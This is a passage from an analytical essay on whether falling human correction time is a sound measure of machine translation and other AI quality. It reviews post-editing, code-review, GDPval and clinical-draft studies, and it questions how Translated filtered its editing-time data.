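An editing time of 1.9 seconds per word could come from a careless edit of the original draft or from a thorough edit of a draft with a quarter fewer errors. Even halving the errors in a draft may not reduce the number that reach readers. If errors fall from ten to five but editors find only 60% of them instead of 80%, editing time falls by a third and readers still get two errors.

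In real editing, people who read more carefully usually find more errors, so a careless edit probably takes even less time than the model predicts. Optional changes also take time without removing any errors.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* describes two groups who corrected the same drafts with different results. The drafts were French translations of research abstracts on natural language processing. One group was 16 researchers from that field, and the other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics, including students and professors. In the 24 drafts that annotators checked for both groups, the researchers left 68 errors untouched (19% of the errors) and the language specialists left 131 (37%). The drafts averaged 62 points out of 100, the researchers' finished texts 87, and the language specialists' finished texts 78.

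The researchers also edited more. Across the whole collection, their HTER ranged from 14% to 24% depending on the translation system, while the language specialists' ranged from 7% to 11%. The same systems would seem about twice as good if judged by the language specialists' edits. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language specialists, because the researchers were often editing their own abstracts and knew what they had meant. That knowledge also meant the researchers could spot a wrong technical term that someone else might accept.

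### Better drafts, less work

Even though editors differ, a study can still show a link between effort and quality if the same people edit drafts from several systems. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), Sanchez-Torron and Koehn built nine English–Spanish systems of decreasing quality by repeatedly halving the training text, from 14.7 million sentences to 57,000. Nine professional translators corrected the systems' translations of four news articles of about 650 words each. Each translator worked on every sentence once and saw roughly the same amount of output from each system, so a slow translator affected all the systems about equally.

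Drafts from the best system took 4.06 seconds per word to edit, and drafts from the worst took 5.03. BLEU, an automatic score based on overlap with a human translation, accounted for 83% of the variation in the systems' average editing times. On average, each extra BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%.

The researchers also annotated the errors in the finished translations. They set a pass mark that would allow one minor error in a 20-word sentence, but not two. About 24% of the sentences edited from the worst system's drafts failed, compared with 11% for the best system. Across the nine systems, drafts that took longer to edit tended to have more failing sentences after editing. The model predicts this pattern if editors find a similar share of the errors in every draft.

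The evidence that better systems lead to better finished texts is weaker than the evidence that they reduce editing time. The best finished texts came from the sixth-best system, and the only statistically significant difference in failure rates was between that system and the worst one. The researchers also found no link between a translator's editing time and the quality of the finished text. One translator averaged 2.98 seconds per word and had 12% of sentences fail, while another averaged 6.36 seconds and had 14% fail. In this experiment, a shorter editing time indicated a better draft but did not indicate how good the editor was.

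All nine systems used the older statistical method, and editors had to make roughly one change for every two words. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* repeated the test with much better drafts. Fifteen professionals post-edited Czech translations of news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. The drafts came from 13 neural systems, most of them similar in quality. Editors changed less when the system had a higher BLEU score, but they didn't reliably work faster. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds per word across all 13 systems, but with 0.51 fewer among the eight best. The researchers took these conflicting figures as a sign that the relationship is uncertain.

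Some of the uncertainty comes from the design. Only one person edited each system's version of each document, so a system's average depended heavily on which editors got its drafts. Two systems less than one BLEU point apart took 4.1 and 8.25 seconds per word, probably more because of the editors than the drafts. The researchers also capped thinking time at 10 seconds per word to exclude breaks, and they note that the choice of filter strongly affects the results. The experiment therefore shows that a small improvement in a good system is hard to detect this way, but it doesn't rule out an effect of draft quality on editing time.

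In the review phase, 17 other professionals corrected the edited texts and graded the remaining errors from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). Average severity per sentence had no significant relationship with the BLEU score of the system that produced the draft. Post-editing greatly reduced severity. Translations from one of the strongest systems scored 0.83 when reviewers received them unedited, but 0.28, the lowest score of all, after post-editing.

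The number of changes can be a misleading measure of quality. Reviewers graded the errors in the unedited translations as far more severe than the average of 0.51, but changed these translations about as much as a typical post-edited text. Time was more informative here, since reviewers spent 4.0 seconds per word on the unedited version and 2.3 on the post-edited one.

### When a more fluent draft has fewer errors

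Newer systems can also differ in how natural their translations sound, which may affect how many errors editors notice. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires tested this with two French translations, both by GPT-5, of a 594-word British newspaper editorial on the future of the European Union. For the plain draft, the researchers asked only for a translation. For the idiomatic draft, they also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and for natural French in place of phrases copied from English.

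Two experienced translators marked 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one. Twelve master's students, all native speakers of French, then had 110 minutes to correct one of the drafts to full quality. The researchers randomly gave six students the plain draft and six the idiomatic one, without saying where the drafts came from. Afterwards, the two translators separately classified every change the students had made and every error they had missed.

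The paper's totals include missed errors as a type of edit, so they overstate how many changes the students made. The following table subtracts the missed errors and averages the two annotators' counts.

| Average per student | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Changes made | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| Errors fully corrected | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Errors left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
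| Errors corrected only partly or wrongly | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| New errors introduced | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| All faults in the finished text | 27.3 | 22.3 |

Students missed 49.2% of the errors in the plain draft and 70.8% of those in the idiomatic one. Those given the idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors but left about two more untouched. The English editorial described a war that had "horrified European populations", but the idiomatic draft left out "European" and said only that the war had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques" (public opinion). Three of the six students didn't restore the word. The French phrase reads well, so they could have found the omission only by comparing it with the English.

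Counting every fault reverses the result. Students working on the plain draft made more failed corrections and introduced more new errors, so their finished texts had about 27 faults, compared with 22 for the idiomatic draft. Even if partial corrections count as successes, texts from the idiomatic draft had slightly fewer faults, 21.5 compared with 23.9. Less editing went with fewer faults overall, even though more of the machine's errors remained.

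The amount of editing nevertheless made the difference between the drafts look nearly twice as large as it was. Students made 40% fewer changes to the idiomatic draft than to the plain one, but it had only 23% fewer errors, and the finished texts based on it had 18% fewer faults.

The experiment can't establish how common this is. It used one text and a small group of students with little training in post-editing, and it didn't record editing time. The annotators also considered some of the idiomatic draft's errors more serious, so its 22 errors may have done as much harm as the plain draft's 27. One group may also have checked more carefully than the other, since individual students varied widely. But four of the six students with the plain draft missed a smaller share of errors than anyone with the idiomatic draft, so one or two careless students don't explain the gap.

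Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted fluent French too much, or paid less attention because they had less to do. In either case, the share of errors found would fall as drafts became more fluent, so correction effort would fall faster than the number of errors.

### What professionals miss

Findings about students may not apply to professionals. Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, gave 30 professionals and 30 translation students the same sentences and recorded their eye movements and keystrokes. The two groups recognised and corrected errors differently. Professionals still miss many errors, including serious ones.

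In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced professionals corrected Dutch translations produced by a language model. The researchers had planted two critical errors in each 200-word text, such as a reversed negation or a serious omission. Without help, the professionals fixed 62.5% of the planted errors. They fixed about 91% when software highlighted possible errors, and 84% when it also suggested corrections. The two rates with help are probably higher than they would be with ordinary software, because the researchers added highlights by hand wherever the software had missed a planted error.

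Editors worked at about the same speed with and without highlights, and an experienced translator gave the finished texts similar scores. The study had so few participants that it could have missed moderate differences, but under the model, critical errors might also have little effect on editing time. Raising the share of critical errors found from 62.5% to 91% means about 0.6 more corrections per text. At 15 seconds each, these corrections would add roughly 0.04 seconds per word, or about 1% of the editing time. An editor can therefore miss a sentence that means the opposite of the source with almost no effect on average editing time.

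Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of professional editing at Google, reported in *Beyond Human-Only*. Professionals edited English–German and Chinese–English translations by the top machine system at WMT in 2023, a mid-ranked system and a human translator. Other experts scored the texts before and after editing with MQM, which weights errors by severity and gives better texts lower scores.

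| Draft | Segments changed | Error score before | Error score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, mid-ranked system | 87% | 6.45 | 3.83 | 41% |
| English–German, GPT-4 | 68% | 3.30 | 2.98 | 10% |
| English–German, human | 35% | 3.79 | 3.53 | 7% |
| Chinese–English, mid-ranked system | 86% | 3.98 | 2.23 | 44% |
| Chinese–English, top system | 71% | 2.22 | 1.87 | 16% |
| Chinese–English, human | 47% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 7% |

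The comparison between machine drafts supports using correction effort as a measure of capability. In both language pairs, professionals changed fewer segments in the top system's drafts than in the mid-ranked system's, and the finished texts were better. However, the top system's drafts were much better to begin with, and the study counted changes but did not record how long they took.

Editing also removed a much smaller share of the problems when the draft was good. Professionals changed two-thirds of GPT-4's segments but reduced the error score by only a tenth. They may have missed subtler errors, as the students did with the idiomatic draft, or introduced new ones. Some of the remaining penalties may instead have reflected disagreement between experts about acceptable wording, which no editor could have removed. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

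In English–German, professional editors changed only about half as many segments in the human translations as in GPT-4's drafts, even though the human translations had a worse error score. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 made more minor errors, while the human translator made more major ones. But experts had found errors in 62% of the human segments, and the editors changed only 35%. A second round of human editing didn't help, leaving the score at 3.70. When Google's Gemini model edited the same human translations, the score improved to 2.76, so there had been plenty left to correct.

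Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the phrasing is familiar, and notice them more easily in machine translations, where the phrasing is less familiar. If that is right, editors may also overlook more errors as machine translations become more like human ones. This would also complicate Translated's plan to compare how long editors take to check a machine's work and a colleague's. The two times could become equal because the translations are equally good or because editors trust them equally.

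A sentence may need more work even after an editor has corrected it. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) examined texts from the European Commission's German translation department. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a technical term or a stylistic error, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. The researchers suspect the machine's wording had primed the post-editors.

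### When to trust a fall in effort

A fall in editing effort is good evidence of better drafts if the finished texts contain as few errors as before. If editors introduce no errors, the number of corrections equals the number of errors in the draft minus the number left after editing. Suppose old drafts have 50 errors per thousand words, new ones have 30, and 10 remain after editing in both cases. Corrections fall from 40 to 20 per thousand words because the new system makes 20 fewer errors.

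For this reason, Translated's statement that error counts in its delivered work did not change significantly matters more to its case than the number of sentences it measured. But even when final quality is stable, effort doesn't fall by the same percentage as errors. In this example, errors in the draft fall by 40% but corrections fall by half. The missed-error rate also rises from 20% to 33%, perhaps only because the easy-to-spot errors are gone.

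When no one has counted the remaining errors, the best evidence that less editing means fewer remain comes from comparisons like Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's, in which the same editors correct the same texts and the systems differ widely. The evidence is much weaker when the drafts are nearly right, when a new system is more fluent than the old one, or when editors have changed their software or working habits. If a rare mistake could do serious harm, as in a contract or a medical leaflet, someone should check the finished text even when everything else has stayed the same.

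The people checking the edited text should see the source but not know which system produced the draft or how long the editing took. An automatic score is a poor substitute for human checking. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, both groups of editors improved the drafts by less than one point out of 100 on the automatic measure COMET, while human annotators found improvements of 26 points for the researchers and 16 for the language specialists.

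Human checkers miss errors too. Researchers can estimate how often by planting errors in the text, though the estimate covers only the kinds of error they plant. They can also have two people mark the same text independently and then compare the lists. Suppose one person marks 20 errors, the other marks 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the errors on the first person's list. If the second person also found half of all the errors in the text, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so both people missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to see.

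## Correction time in software, medicine and other expert work

People in many other jobs now check and fix AI output, and timing much of their work raises the same problems as timing translators. Grammar correction is the closest to post-editing. A program revises a writer's sentence, and an editor then fixes whatever the program missed or got wrong.

### Timing grammar correction

For *Time Is Effort*, eight professional editors corrected 5,789 English sentences from two standard tests. Each sentence appeared in its original form and as corrected by each of two grammar tools, GECToR and GEC-PD. A different editor handled each version, so no editor had the advantage of seeing a sentence twice. A survey program recorded how long each correction took, and the researchers discarded any that took more than 250 seconds.

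| Starting text | Seconds per sentence | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 31.2 | 1.91 |
| GECToR's version | 26.8 | 1.57 |
| GEC-PD's version | 27.5 | 1.67 |

The tools saved about four seconds per sentence, or 12–14%. Editors who started from a tool's version were faster even though they also had the original to read. Their finished sentences scored slightly higher against the tests' official answers than those edited without a tool, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the saving.

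Timing editors is expensive, so the researchers used these records to build a formula that predicts editing time from the length of the sentence and the number and type of changes. Its predictions correlated with the actual times at about 0.57 and so accounted for roughly a third of the variation. For sentences that took about half a minute to edit, the predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, depending on the version of the formula. Rewording had the largest effect on editing time, more than five times that of spelling changes.

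The researchers then used the formula to rank 33 sets of corrections, mostly from grammar tools, and compared the results with rankings from three earlier studies with human judges. If people prefer output that needs less work, the correlation should be negative. In a study of six tools, it was −0.94 for one set of texts and −0.63 for another. But in a newer study of 15 sets of corrections it was +0.63, so people tended to prefer the sets that, by the formula's estimate, needed more correction. Leaving out three outliers changed the correlation to −0.27.

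The newer study included corrections by GPT-3.5 and by people. These made two to three times as many changes as the other corrections, and the judges liked them. The formula compared all the outputs with independently corrected sentences, so it probably counted good rewriting as something an editor would have to undo. Translation researchers face the same problem when they compare a draft with an independent translation. A simple count of word edits agreed with the human rankings about as well as predicted time did.

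### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check some AI-written code automatically by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines how much work remains after code passes such tests. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

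The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix an attempt. The four attempts that had passed the automatic tests would need 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the projects' own programmers had taken on average to do the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One also had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests hadn't caught.

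The reviewers estimated these times by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, and METR describes the estimates as very rough. Someone who knew the project well might have worked faster or found more to fix.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers.

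The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore made a large adjustment, treating 68% as the human standard, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Like post-editors, maintainers disagree about what needs fixing. Some of their objections to the AI's code were about style, but others were about code that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else.

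The models' scores on the automatic tests averaged 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Test scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster, although METR considers that evidence weak. If the difference in growth is real, AI progress would appear faster when measured by test scores than by acceptance rates. METR also cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after feedback. An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether a rejected change needs two more minutes of work or two more hours.

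Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked a sample of 27 tasks for this problem and found it in one.

### What gets merged, and how fast

Records from real projects cover far more code, but whether a project merges a change depends on more than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 fixes that involved AI agents. Projects merged 65% of them, ranging from 43% for the agent Devin to 82% for OpenAI's Codex. Of the fixes closed without merging, 18% had failed tests and 15% were wrong or incomplete. But for 22%, another fix had already solved the problem, and for 9%, the discussion had stopped.

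The time a project takes to merge a change is harder still to interpret. According to *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), projects merged 57% of AI agents' attempts to make code run faster or more efficiently, compared with 65% of people's. Yet the median time to merge was 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) for the agents' changes and 2.65 hours for people's. The agents' lower acceptance rate suggests that their changes weren't merged faster because the code was better.

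Two minutes is barely enough time to read a sizeable code change. The programmer who gave the agent the task may often have checked the code before submitting it, so the recorded time would leave out most of the review. In other cases, perhaps nobody checked it carefully. Terribile similarly couldn't rule out carelessness as the reason revisers worked faster on post-edited texts.

### Timing the whole task

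Besides correcting AI output, a programmer working with AI writes instructions, waits for the system to respond, tests the result and does some of the work unaided. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) therefore timed whole tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the METR researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

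| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers took longer with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made, which a person can't observe without doing the same task with and without AI.

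Screen recordings suggest that correction alone doesn't explain the slowdown. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Correction would take about 11 of the 119 minutes, so even if the AI's output needed no checking or fixing, the task would still take 108. The 9% is probably too low, though, because work on AI code that failed a test may have counted as debugging.

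Developers also lost time on output they never used. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all of its code. A study that timed only corrections to accepted code would miss that hour. Translation programs that time each sentence normally include the seconds an editor spends on a draft before deleting it.

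The result applies to experienced developers working on code they knew well, with tools from early 2025. There was some evidence that AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they knew best. As in translation, a system's usefulness depends partly on how well its user can do the task without it.

Beginning in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks that would have shown it.

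Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out one such task can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The full list would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

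Newer tools also make working time harder to define. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, so they found it difficult to say how long the first had taken. A forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers would have all these problems. Translators, like developers, can choose which jobs to accept, but an editor correcting a sentence is normally working on only that sentence.

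### Review time in professional work

GDPval is an OpenAI test that compares AI output with work by experts in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also calculated whether experts would save time by letting AI try each task first. In their simplest scenario, the expert reviews the AI's work and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

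Expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task unaided

On the 220 tasks in the analysis, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 to review an AI's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate, or how often experts preferred its work to a human expert's, was 39%. If an expert reviews every AI version and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

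| Model | Win rate | Speed compared with an expert, ignoring review | Speed including review and redone work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the least useful. It produced its work in little more than a minute, but experts would have lost time by using it because they would have had to redo so much. Review time also limits the gain from better models. Even if GPT-5 won every comparison, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its work, so the process would be only about 3.6 times as fast as working unaided. Reading time similarly limits the gain in post-editing.

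The formula assumes that the expert always recognises work that isn't good enough, so it leaves out errors the expert misses and the time someone later spends dealing with them. In the test, two experts judging the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time. They could also compare the AI's work with a human version, which a professional using AI at work wouldn't normally have.

The formula is probably too pessimistic in another respect. It assumes the expert starts again from scratch, whereas a translator keeps the good parts of a draft. When other experts examined the cases GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human version. Many of these results might have needed only minor changes, or none.

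About 3% of GPT-5's losses involved catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that could cause physical harm. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't include the consequences of such mistakes. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, about 2% of its results would be catastrophic. If reviewers missed half of these and each missed one took 75 hours to fix, the average task would take about 45 minutes longer, which is as much time as the AI had saved.

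### Drafted messages and notes in medicine

Many hospitals let patients send questions to their doctors online, and some now use AI to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such systems. Reviewers often rated the drafts about as highly as clinicians' own replies, but clinicians seldom used them. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. They spent as much time reading and writing messages as before, but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

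Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to AI-drafted replies to patient messages spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and also reports inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt the drafts eased their burden.

The programmers believed they had saved time when they hadn't. Many of these clinicians reported instead that the work felt easier, and they may have been right, because editing a tactful reply may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, even if both take the same time.

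Unneeded drafts can also cancel out the time that useful ones save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a system at a large New York health provider that drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. If both figures applied to the same 100 messages, the drafts would save at most 400 seconds on the 20 replies, and clinicians would lose all of that if they spent five seconds looking at each of the 80 unneeded drafts. An average taken only from sent replies would not include this time.

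In medicine, AI can match a colleague, Translated's benchmark for human parity, and still leave clinicians with most of the editing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how much of a draft a clinician would delete and how much they would add. The best AI drafts would reduce editing by an estimated 25–26%, and another clinician's reply, used as a draft, would reduce it by 24%. About three-quarters of the editing would remain in both cases because clinicians differ so much in what they want to tell a patient.

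The estimate is probably too severe. Seegmiller and colleagues didn't time anyone, and they compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. A clinician who saw the draft first might have accepted much of it. The models' one consistent weakness was that they rarely asked about symptoms. Without special prompting or training, they did so in only 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. An editor could easily approve a clear, friendly draft without noticing the missing question, just as translation students overlooked missing words in fluent French.

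*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also identifies omissions as especially hard to catch. It cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note, but few studies measure editing effort.

In a simulated study by Chen and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of drafted messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. The doctors who edited the drafts said they worked more efficiently, and their replies became more consistent. Anchoring on the drafts could explain the consistency, but the drafts may also have reminded doctors of useful advice. To tell whether the time saved was worthwhile, researchers would need to count the dangerous errors left in the edited replies.

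### Faults that cost more to fix later

A reviewer can also overlook a fault in code because nothing visible goes wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that AI agents made to improve software performance. Of 30 merged changes, nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests never covered. Many changes came with new tests, but most of these tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had fixed anything.

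An error in a translated sentence can do great harm, but correcting the sentence usually takes about as long a year later as on the first day. Code can take much longer to correct later because programmers build on it. If an AI writes a function that rounds some payments incorrectly, a reviewer who notices right away might fix it in ten minutes. If nobody notices for a year, someone may have to trace the fault from customers' complaints, correct thousands of stored records and rewrite other code that relied on the wrong amounts.

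Comparing reviewers by correction time alone can favour the wrong one. For example, one reviewer might spend 30 minutes on each change and miss a fault in one change out of ten, while another spends 10 minutes and misses a fault in three out of ten. The table adds the average cost of repairing the missed faults later.

| Later repair time per missed fault | Careful reviewer, total minutes per change | Quick reviewer, total minutes per change |
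|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 | 28 |
| 5 hours | 60 | 100 |

The quick reviewer saves time overall if missed faults take little time to repair, but loses far more if each takes five hours. The recorded review time would be 20 minutes shorter in both cases. Clinical notes may have a similar problem, since other doctors rely on them, and a missing allergy can affect treatment long after someone approved the note.

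To measure correction time after approval, researchers would have to follow AI-written code for months and record how long people spent finding and fixing its faults. They would have to do the same for comparable human-written code, which also has hidden faults.

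## Whether the falling trend supports a forecast

A forecast needs figures that measure the same thing every year, though an experiment can compare two systems fairly without them. Translated drew its trend from a selected part of more than 2 billion edits, and its translators changed engines twice during that period. Both facts affect the trend's slope and what reaching one second would mean.

### Which sentences count

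Translated gives a reason for nearly every rule it used to select sentences. ModernMT gives the reason for excluding sentences that matched an earlier translation in a translation memory. The last column of the table lists possible side effects.

| Rule | Company's reason | Possible effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Only sentences the translator changed | Unchanged ones carry no information about editing time | Hides progress that comes from flawless drafts |
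| Nothing slower than 10 seconds per word | Such times suggest interruptions or unusual complexity | Hides difficult sentences |
| No match in a translation memory | New sentences are the main challenge for machine translation | Leaves fewer routine sentences as memories grow |
| Six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Plenty of data, and machine translation already works well | Says little about other languages |
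| No jobs for large customers | Customised engines and memories make them much faster than average | Leaves out some of the best results |
| No adaptation between variants, such as British and American English | Not representative of translation | Probably small |
| Only completed jobs of high quality | None given | Keeps out careless work, but may make quality look stable |

Leaving out large customers and memory matches removes some of the company's easiest work, which probably raises the averages, so the company wasn't simply picking flattering sentences. The effect on the slope is harder to judge. For example, if a customer's orders grew until it counted as large, its jobs would leave the series just as its engine was becoming well adapted.

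The choice of languages limits the forecast more clearly. Trombetti told TNW that the forecast applied to at least the top ten languages, but the series covers only six, which the company chose partly because machines already translated them well. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* tests nine of the languages customers request most often, and four of those (Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Korean) are missing from the series.

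The quality rule also weakens one of the company's main safeguards, its finding that errors in delivered work stayed about the same. If the company counted errors only in the jobs it had selected for high quality, the rule would partly guarantee that result.

Sentence length can also change the average. *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, 2012) describes a field test with 12 professional translators. With machine suggestions available, a sentence took about 4 seconds plus 3.6 seconds for each word. That makes 4.4 seconds per word for a five-word sentence and 3.8 for a 20-word one. If a company's work shifted from product labels to long reports, its editing time per word would fall even if the translation engine stayed the same.

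### Sentences that nobody changed

Translated points out that an unchanged sentence provides no information about how long a correction takes. But the number of unchanged sentences shows how often a draft needs no correction, and an engine can improve a great deal on that measure without making the remaining corrections much quicker.

The following example uses invented figures and sentences of equal length. Checking a sentence that needs no changes takes 1 second per word.

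| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sentences | 20%, at 1 second per word | 60%, at 1 second per word |
| Changed sentences | 80%, at 3.5 seconds per word | 40%, at 3 seconds per word |
| Average for changed sentences only | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average for all sentences | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The translators' work has fallen by 40%, but a series that counts only changed sentences falls by 14%.

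A series that covers only changed sentences can rise even while drafts improve. Suppose half of all sentences need a light edit at 2 seconds per word and half need a heavy one at 4, for an average of 3. A better engine then gets half of the light cases right, and those sentences take only 1 second per word. The average for all sentences falls to 2.75, but the average for changed sentences rises to 3.33 because a larger share of them need heavy editing.

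The size of this effect depends on how many sentences editors leave unchanged, which varies widely. Kirchner (2020), in *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale*, reports that translators working for Dell left 12% of English–German machine-translated segments unchanged. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, report that translators in an experiment at an insurance company left between 62% and 80% unchanged, depending on the language. The insurance translators had instructions to correct spelling and grammar but not style, which probably explains part of the gap. Translated doesn't say what share of its own sentences the rule removed.

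A better argument for the rule than Translated's is that times for unchanged sentences can be unreliable. Of the 1,890 unchanged segments in Kirchner's sample, 1,389 had no recorded time because the software let translators approve a segment without opening it. Counting those as zero seconds would make the drafts look better than they were. But Translated must have some usable times, since it cites the steady time for perfect drafts as evidence that its software had little effect. It could publish those times, and the share of sentences they cover, alongside the main trend.

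The filter could also exaggerate progress. If editors began making tiny changes to sentences they would once have left alone, these quick edits would enter the average and lower it.

### The ten-second limit

Some very slow times are recording errors, such as when a translator goes to lunch with a sentence open, but others reflect real work. Translated says it set its limit because of both interruptions and unusually high complexity, so it knows that the limit removes some of the hardest sentences.

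Suppose 90% of sentences take 3 seconds per word and the other 10% take 9. All of them are within the limit, and the average is 3.6. Some years later, the easier sentences take 2.5 seconds per word, but the hard ones contain subtler errors and take 12. The true average falls only slightly, to 3.45, but the reported average drops to 2.5 because the hard sentences now exceed the limit and are excluded.

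The limit can also understate the company's progress. If an old engine's worst drafts took 15 seconds per word to correct and a new engine's take 9, these sentences now fall under the limit and raise the average, even though translators save 6 seconds per word. Poor drafts were presumably more common in 2015 than in 2022, so the limit may have removed more sentences from the early years and made progress look slower than it was. Without knowing what share of sentences was removed each year, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

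Removing slow times lowers an average even if nothing else changes. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, explains that response times in psychology experiments cluster at the fast end and have a long tail of slow ones, so cutting off the tail produces an average below the true one.

Results can vary greatly with the limit on how long a segment may have been open. In Kirchner's German data, machine-translated segments took 76% longer to edit than partial matches from a translation memory. When Kirchner counted only segments open for up to a minute, which kept 81% of the machine-translated segments, the gap shrank to 25%.

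Translated has used more than one limit on time per word. Federico and colleagues kept sentences that took between 0.5 and 30 seconds per word, removing 4.5% of the words as too slow and 2% as too fast. Matecat's *Quality report* sets the upper limit at 25 seconds for its measure of how much translators edit. None of these limits is obviously wrong, but it would help to know whether the trend looks the same at 10, 25 and 30 seconds.

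Matecat did solve another problem, which was timing. The 2012 test had to discard 18% of its words because translators had moved between sentences in ways the software couldn't time. Matecat adds up the time from every visit to a sentence, so the timing data remain usable when translators return to a difficult passage.

### Engines that change and learn

Translated's explanation for the smooth line, that translators switched engines gradually, is plausible, but it makes the line harder to extend.

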